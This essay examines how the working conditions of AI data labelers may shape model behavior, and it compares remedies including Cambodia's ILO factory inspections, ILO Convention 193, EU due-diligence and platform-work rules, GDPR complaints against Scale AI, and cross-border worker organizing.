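Each remaining human label could count for more. Suppose a developer used to train on a million human labels and now uses 10,000 to adjust an AI judge, which then makes ten million comparisons. Each human label influences a thousand AI judgments on average. If the raters share a slight bias toward comforting answers and the judge learns it, the bias can affect all ten million comparisons. More comparisons would not average out the bias, because the same judge would make them all.

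The first possibility is more convincing for mathematics, code and professional work, where programs and specialists now provide much of the feedback. The second is more plausible for tone, agreement and regional ideas of what is offensive, because those judgments have no answer key. It may also apply to adversarial testing, because a hurried tester who fails to find a dangerous response leaves the same record as a careful one who shows that the model is safe.

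But if each label has more influence, low-wage workers don't necessarily have more. A developer that needs only 10,000 labels could have five people judge each item carefully for $50,000, at a dollar a judgment. That is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on data. The more important the labels become, the more reason the developer has to buy them from better-paid people. Old labels may also keep some influence if today's judges learned from models trained on them, and better working conditions now would not correct those labels.

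To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to know how many human labels go into each model, what the labels are for and where the raters live. Spending figures alone would mislead them, because one hour of work at Mercor's stated average pay costs as much as 78 hours at the Egyptian average.

A developer could also test directly whether raters' working conditions affect a chatbot's behavior. It could adjust one AI judge with labels from hurried, poorly trained raters and another with labels from similar people who had enough time and training. Both judges would use the same written principles, and each would train a copy of the same chatbot. If the two chatbots behaved alike, the principles would be shaping their behavior more than the labels, and the raters' conditions would matter little for alignment. If the first judge's chatbot flattered users more or missed more dangerous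 requests, a small number of badly made labels would still be shaping the model.

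## Which rules and pressures can hold standards up

Unions blocked a plan to lengthen the working day in Karnataka, and judges kept Meta in court in Kenya, but neither gave clients a reason to keep work there. Protections in one host country remain at risk as long as a client can save money by moving the work to another. A remedy for this competition has to reduce that saving. It can reward hosts with better standards, bind rival hosts to those standards too, or make the client responsible for standards wherever it sends the work.

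### Cambodia's inspected factories

The best-studied remedy comes from the clothing industry. In 1999 the United States still set quotas on clothing imports from most poorer countries. It agreed to raise Cambodia's quota by up to 14 percent a year, and later 18 percent, if Cambodian factories substantially complied with labor law. ILO inspectors began checking the factories in 2001. The extra quota went to the country as a whole, so a factory could have mistreated its workers and relied on other factories to earn it. The Cambodian government prevented this by giving quota only to factories that admitted the inspectors.

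Buyers could not get the extra quota by moving to a country with weaker rules, so better standards attracted orders. Garment jobs in Cambodia more than tripled between 1998 and 2004, to roughly 270,000, though they would probably have grown anyway because the industry was only a few years old. But Berik and Rodgers (2010), who compared Cambodia with Bangladesh in *Options for Enforcing Labour Standards*, concluded that linking trade to labor standards had improved compliance without holding back exports or jobs.

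The import limits ended worldwide in January 2005, and so did Cambodia's reward. The government still required exporters to accept inspections, hoping that brands worried about scandal would keep buying. Temporary American and European limits on Chinese clothing helped jobs keep growing until the financial crisis of 2008.

Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012) found in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* that compliance improved more slowly after the ILO stopped publishing results for named factories in 2006, but most factories did not return to their old violations. The ILO began naming factories again in 2014, and Robertson (2020) found in *Lights On* that compliance then rose.

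Inspections did much less for wages, because the inspectors helped to enforce existing Cambodian law, which kept the garment workers' minimum at $45 a month from 2000 to the end of 2006. It took pressure from workers to raise the minimum substantially. The large increases came after mass strikes in the winter of 2013–14, when security forces shot dead at least four people. By January 2015 the minimum had gone from $80 to $128.

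In 2007 the ILO and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, began extending the model to other countries as Better Work. Researchers at Tufts University surveyed nearly 15,000 workers and 2,000 managers in five of these countries. *Progress and Potential* (2016) reports their findings, including less verbal abuse and a gender pay gap that narrowed by up to 17 percent. Training supervisors, especially women, raised productivity by 22 percent. The ILO and the IFC published these results about their own program, but the training result is fairly convincing because it comes from a randomized trial.

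Inspections can also push work into places that inspectors don't visit. *Work Faster or Get Out*, a 2015 investigation of Cambodian garment factories, found worse conditions in small workshops that took overflow orders from exporters and escaped inspection. The best remedy is to make exporters disclose their subcontractors and let inspectors visit those workshops too.

AI data work has no import quota that a government could offer as a reward. Public contracts may be the nearest substitute. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI office raised the ceiling of its agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. A government with contracts this large could require its vendors to admit independent inspectors, and a vendor could not escape the requirement by moving its labeling to another country.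 But the United States would have to be willing to impose it, and it was one of eight countries that voted against the ILO's platform-work convention, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* (2026).

### What the platform-work convention would equalize

Convention 193, the ILO's June 2026 treaty on platform work, covers online work as well as driving and delivery. It could in principle bind every host country, but there is no public sign that any country had ratified it by early December 2026. Labor groups in the Philippines were campaigning for ratification in June, as Ecaldre (2026) reported in *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*. Unions in Mauritius met their labor minister about the treaty in September, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

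Six months is early for an ILO convention to be ratified. The 2019 convention on violence and harassment got its first ratification after a year. The 1996 convention on home work is a more worrying precedent. It concerns people who do piecework at home, as many data workers do, and fewer than 20 countries have ratified it in 30 years. Argentina is the only large data-work host among them.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) comes into force twelve months after the second ratification. A country that ratifies it generally can't withdraw for the first ten years. This could help competing countries that don't trust each other, because a government could raise its standards knowing that a rival that had also ratified couldn't quickly withdraw.

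However, the convention would leave the largest cost difference in place. It would require platforms to pay employees at least the minimum wage, but would only require governments to consider a similar rule for the self-employed. Even if Kenya and the Philippines both ratified it, a platform could still save money by sending tasks to whichever country decided against a minimum for self-employed workers.

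The treaty would do more to equalize rights that cost little. Platforms would have to tell workers how automated systems affect their work, and explain in writing any significant automated decision that harms their access to work. Workers could also ask for a review when such a system closes their account or withholds money they are owed.

This last right may be weaker than it looks, because a platform whose terms give nothing for rejected work could argue that it owed the worker nothing. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a review must involve a person who can reverse the decision, but the convention's text requires only "appropriate human involvement." De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, so governments may read the convention less generously than he does.

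Governments can also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. They must first consult employers and workers, and they must give the ILO their reasons. A country afraid of losing data work might try to exclude online labelers, though it would have to defend the exclusion in public.

Outsourcing firms mostly fall outside the convention, because an ordinary one with staff and team leaders probably doesn't meet its definition of a digital labor platform. Such a firm may count as an "intermediary" if it supplies workers to such a platform, as Clickworker does for Microsoft, and a government that permits these arrangements must decide which company is responsible for what. Annotators on Sama's payroll would depend on ordinary labor law.

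A platform is unlikely to leave a country of good labelers because it ratifies the treaty, though this is the usual objection. Explaining decisions and reviewing closed accounts cost a platform little once it has built a system for doing so. A platform might still leave to avoid a minimum wage. Remotasks announced its departure from Kenya by email, and nothing in the treaty clearly prevents other platforms from doing the same.

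### A floor shared by neighbors

A few neighboring countries that host data work might agree on stricter rules sooner than the whole world would. Kenya and Uganda belong to the East African Community, whose common market protocol already commits members to harmonizing their labor laws. A shared minimum labor standard would remove much of what a company saves by moving from Nairobi to Uganda, as President Ruto described. It would not have stopped Meta's content moderation from moving to Ghana, which is in a different regional bloc.

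A regional floor on labor standards would do little for simple image labeling, because clients can move that work out of East Africa. But clients that need Swahili speakers have few alternatives elsewhere, since most Swahili speakers live in East African Community countries. A floor for Swahili data work could therefore hold even if India and the Philippines ignored it, provided clients didn't switch to Swahili speakers living outside the region or to an AI model.

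Pay would be the hardest part to agree on. Uganda's legal minimum wage dates from 1984 and is now worth less than two dollars a month, so even a modest wage floor would be a large change there. Ugandan officials could fairly object that a wage set in Nairobi would take away their main advantage.

One answer is to adjust the wage floor to local prices. The Asia Floor Wage Alliance, a group of unions and labor organizations, has proposed this for garment workers since 2009, but no group of governments has adopted it. An agreement that started with written contracts, paid waiting time and notice of dismissal would be easier to reach and would cost poorer countries less than a common wage.

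### Making the client responsible

The European Union has tried to regulate clients directly. Its 2024 due diligence directive requires large companies to look for human-rights abuses at their suppliers, including those outside Europe, and to prevent or remedy them. After businesses complained about the cost, the EU narrowed the directive in early 2026, before any company had to comply.

| | Adopted in 2024 | After narrowing |
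|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Other companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Cap on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' right to sue | Common EU rule | Left to national law |
| First companies must comply | 2027 | 2029 |

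Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly sell enough in Europe to remain covered. Smaller AI developers and most data vendors probably don't.

This kind of rule comes closest to removing the gain from moving work, because the client has the same duty in Nairobi, Kampala and Manila. A client with worldwide turnover of €100 billion might save €10 million a year by using an abusive vendor. Its largest possible fine would be €3 billion, so a one in 300 chance of that fine each year would cancel the saving. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the directive concerns human-rights abuses rather than every difference in labor law, so a client could probably still move work from a country with a 48-hour week to one that allows 60 hours.

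Nobody can yet show that the directive works. France has had a similar law since 2017. The first judgment on the merits under that law came in December 2023, when a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan for monitoring risks, including those at subcontractors. The ruling is a start, but it concerned paperwork more than pay or hours.

The main objection is that clients will avoid poor countries altogether, since leaving is easier than inspecting. The directive partly addresses this by requiring companies to consider, before suspending a supplier, whether leaving would do more harm than staying. But a company can still avoid risky countries from the start, or say it is leaving for commercial reasons.

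A more direct approach is to make the client pay if its contractor doesn't. California did this for clothing in 2022. Brands there share liability for the unpaid wages of the people who sew their garments, and employers can no longer pay by the piece unless a union contract allows it. Even so, a federal survey of garment contractors in Southern California that year found that 80 percent had broken minimum-wage or overtime rules, though many contractors may not yet have changed their practices in the law's first year.

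For data work, such a law would have to cover data labeled abroad, or companies would save even more by moving the work. It would also have to keep the client responsible alongside the vendor. Workers' lawyers fear that Kenya's proposed liability clause would do the opposite.

### European rules for platform workers

The EU's platform work directive protects workers in Europe, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. When the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Data workers had campaigned for the directive. In February 2024, a group of them took their complaints to a forum at the European Parliament, according to *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*

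The presumption of employment could be worth a lot to people on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for training chatbots. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries said that Outlier's training and meetings were mostly unpaid. One language worker in Portugal estimated that, counting those hours, she really earned about $4 an hour. An employee would be entitled to the minimum wage and normally to pay for compulsory training.

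But the directive raises the cost of hiring only European workers, so companies save more by sending tasks elsewhere. Work that needs local knowledge, such as Italian tax law, would be less likely to move than other work.

Some work could also be done secretly through rented accounts, because higher European pay would make European logins more valuable. AlgorithmWatch found that account owners in Europe already rent their logins to people in poorer countries. Platforms that hire people as employees would have to check their identities, which should make such rentals harder, but the checks create other problems.

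The Austrian privacy group noyb is challenging Outlier's identity checks under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It filed five complaints against Scale AI on October 27, 2026. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) lists one complaint each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. It describes invasive tracking and compulsory biometric checks on a platform with more than 900,000 workers.

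According to Rijo, the complaints allege that tools from companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook tracked people while they worked, and that workers had to scan their faces repeatedly for the verification firm Persona. They also allege that Scale never answered workers' requests for their own data. Scale says the claims are unfounded and that it discloses its practices and gets workers' consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints yet.

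Scale has no main office in the EU, so the complaints can't go to a single lead regulator, and each worker complained in the country where they live. The GDPR applies to a company based outside Europe only for people in Europe. Moderators in Kenya could use it to get their contracts from Sama because Sama had offices in the Netherlands, but an Outlier worker in Kenya probably has no such right against Scale. The law thus gives vendors a small reason to keep both their offices and their workers out of Europe.

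European rules may still spread. *Data Laws at Work* (2025) notes that legislatures elsewhere often look to the EU when they write digital rights for workers. If Kenya or the Philippines copied these rights, a platform would gain less by replacing a European worker with one in Nairobi or Manila. Platforms might also prefer to run one system everywhere, but they can treat workers differently when it saves money, as they do by paying different rates by country.

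Scale presumably scans workers' faces repeatedly to catch rented accounts. If a ruling against the company banned the scans without an alternative, renting would become easier, and clients would know less about whose judgments they were buying. But Scale could stop sharing workers' activity with social networks without making fraud harder to detect.

### Ratings, purchasing codes and lenders' checks

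Fairwork's ratings have changed vendors' policies, including Sama's. But a good score protects a vendor's business only if clients consider scores when choosing vendors. Vota (2026), *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, reports that clients told researchers a vendor's social impact was "the cherry on top." A vendor that raises wages to improve its rating may therefore lose a contract to one that Fairwork has never assessed.

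Purchasing codes are more promising because they apply to the company that sets the price. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, recommends in its guidelines that clients pay workers at least a local living wage, test each task on a small group, provide checked instructions and give workers a way to ask questions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked with the Partnership to apply the guidelines in 2022. A client that follows the same code in every country saves less by moving work, but it can drop the code whenever money is tight.

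The clothing industry has a stronger arrangement. After the Rana Plaza collapse, over 200 brands signed the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding safety agreement with unions. The brands accepted independent inspections and promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least the first two years, so factories could pay for repairs without fearing that their customers would leave at once. No AI company is known to have made a similar promise to a host country.

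Lenders could similarly require a vendor to limit how much of its revenue comes from a single client, or to negotiate a long notice period. The IFC treated hiring poor young people for outsourced digital work as a development strategy, and it checked Sama's safety. Vota argues that neither the IFC nor the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave Sama about $1.6 million in grants, allowed for the risk that one client would leave.

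Giving three months' paid notice to all 1,108 people who lost their jobs in April 2026 would have cost about $1 million, a trivial sum for Meta. That estimate assumes pay of about $301 a month at Sama's Nairobi center, a figure from a study Vota cites. Notice probably would not have kept the contract in Nairobi, but it would have given workers time to look for other jobs and officials time to find another client.

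The same study is the best evidence for taking the jobs objection seriously. Atkin and Schoar, two economists at MIT, randomly divided 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training into groups. Those who got training and a job referral to Sama earned 37 percent more a month than the comparison group, and women earned 60 percent more. Those who got only the training had no measurable gain after two and a half years. The benefit came from access to the job, so a rule that drives such employers away hurts people.

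The study doesn't show that Kenya should weaken its rules. It measured the value of a job that Sama offered while Kenya's labor law was in force. The job paid roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage, so a modest increase in the minimum would not have affected it. Sama's jobs seem to have depended much more on keeping Meta as a client than on keeping wages at the legal minimum.

Refusing harmful contracts can also cost workers income. Vota reports that when Sama dropped its work for OpenAI in 2022, most of the roughly three dozen people doing it moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. A code that requires vendors to refuse traumatic work should also require the client to pay for the workers' transition.

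### Organizing across borders

Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay, mental health care and benefits, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labeling pornography frame by frame before starting a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), he says the work left him with insomnia and damaged his marriage. The association held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026 to sign up new members.

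Organizing in one country can help improve conditions there, but it can also give a client a reason to leave. An alliance reduces that risk if it includes workers in the country the client would move to. In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries, including Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines, formed a global alliance in Nairobi with help from UNI Global Union, an international federation. Including both Kenya and Ghana makes sense because Meta's moderation work moved from Kenya to Ghana.

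The most concrete result so far is an agreement on the right to organize and bargain, which the outsourcing firm Teleperformance signed with UNI in December 2022. It covers the company's staff worldwide, so Teleperformance can't escape it by moving work between its own offices. Clients can still switch to another vendor, so the agreement would protect workers better if Teleperformance's main competitors signed it too. It guarantees rights rather than pay, and there is little public evidence of what it has done for data workers.

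Platform workers are harder to organize because they work at home, often don't know who their colleagues are and can lose access without being told why. One platform used by Google also made workers waive their right to collective legal action, according to SOMO. Governments could ban such waivers at little cost to honest companies. Workers could then share the expense of a case that none could afford alone.

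If workers organize, some clients may well automate sooner or use less visible platforms. That risk is smaller for work that requires regional languages or local judgment, where clients have fewer substitutes. A workers' association that can't win higher pay could still press for written contracts and an end to secrecy about hours, neither of which makes data labeling much more expensive.

### Which remedies would improve the labels

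The purchasing guidelines are the most likely to make labels more accurate, because they ask for tested tasks and clear instructions, and the experimental evidence is strongest for clear instructions. A client that adopts the guidelines mainly to improve label quality might follow the parts about instructions and neglect the part about a living wage.

The ILO convention's right to an explanation could help for a similar reason. A labeler whose account is restricted without explanation may start guessing what the client wants. If she learns why the platform cut her off from tasks, she can correct a misunderstanding. However, the right covers significant automated decisions, not every rejected label. Platforms could go further by explaining ordinary rejections and not penalizing raters who disagree with the majority on questions of taste.

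Good paid training should improve difficult judgments, such as whether a medical answer is safe. Longer notice and steadier contracts might also help, because experienced people would stay. According to the study Vota cites, Sama's agents stayed for 25 months on average in 2020, long enough to learn a client's guidelines well. But no experiment has measured how much accuracy a vendor loses when a client replaces a whole team.

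Minimum wages, shared liability and limits on tracking have a weaker connection to label quality. They could reduce rushing and fear, or lead a vendor to save money by raising quotas. Legislators who want both better jobs and better labels would need to regulate workload as well as pay. For example, they could require vendors to count corrections and reading time as working hours, and let inspectors compare a project's quota with how long its tasks take.
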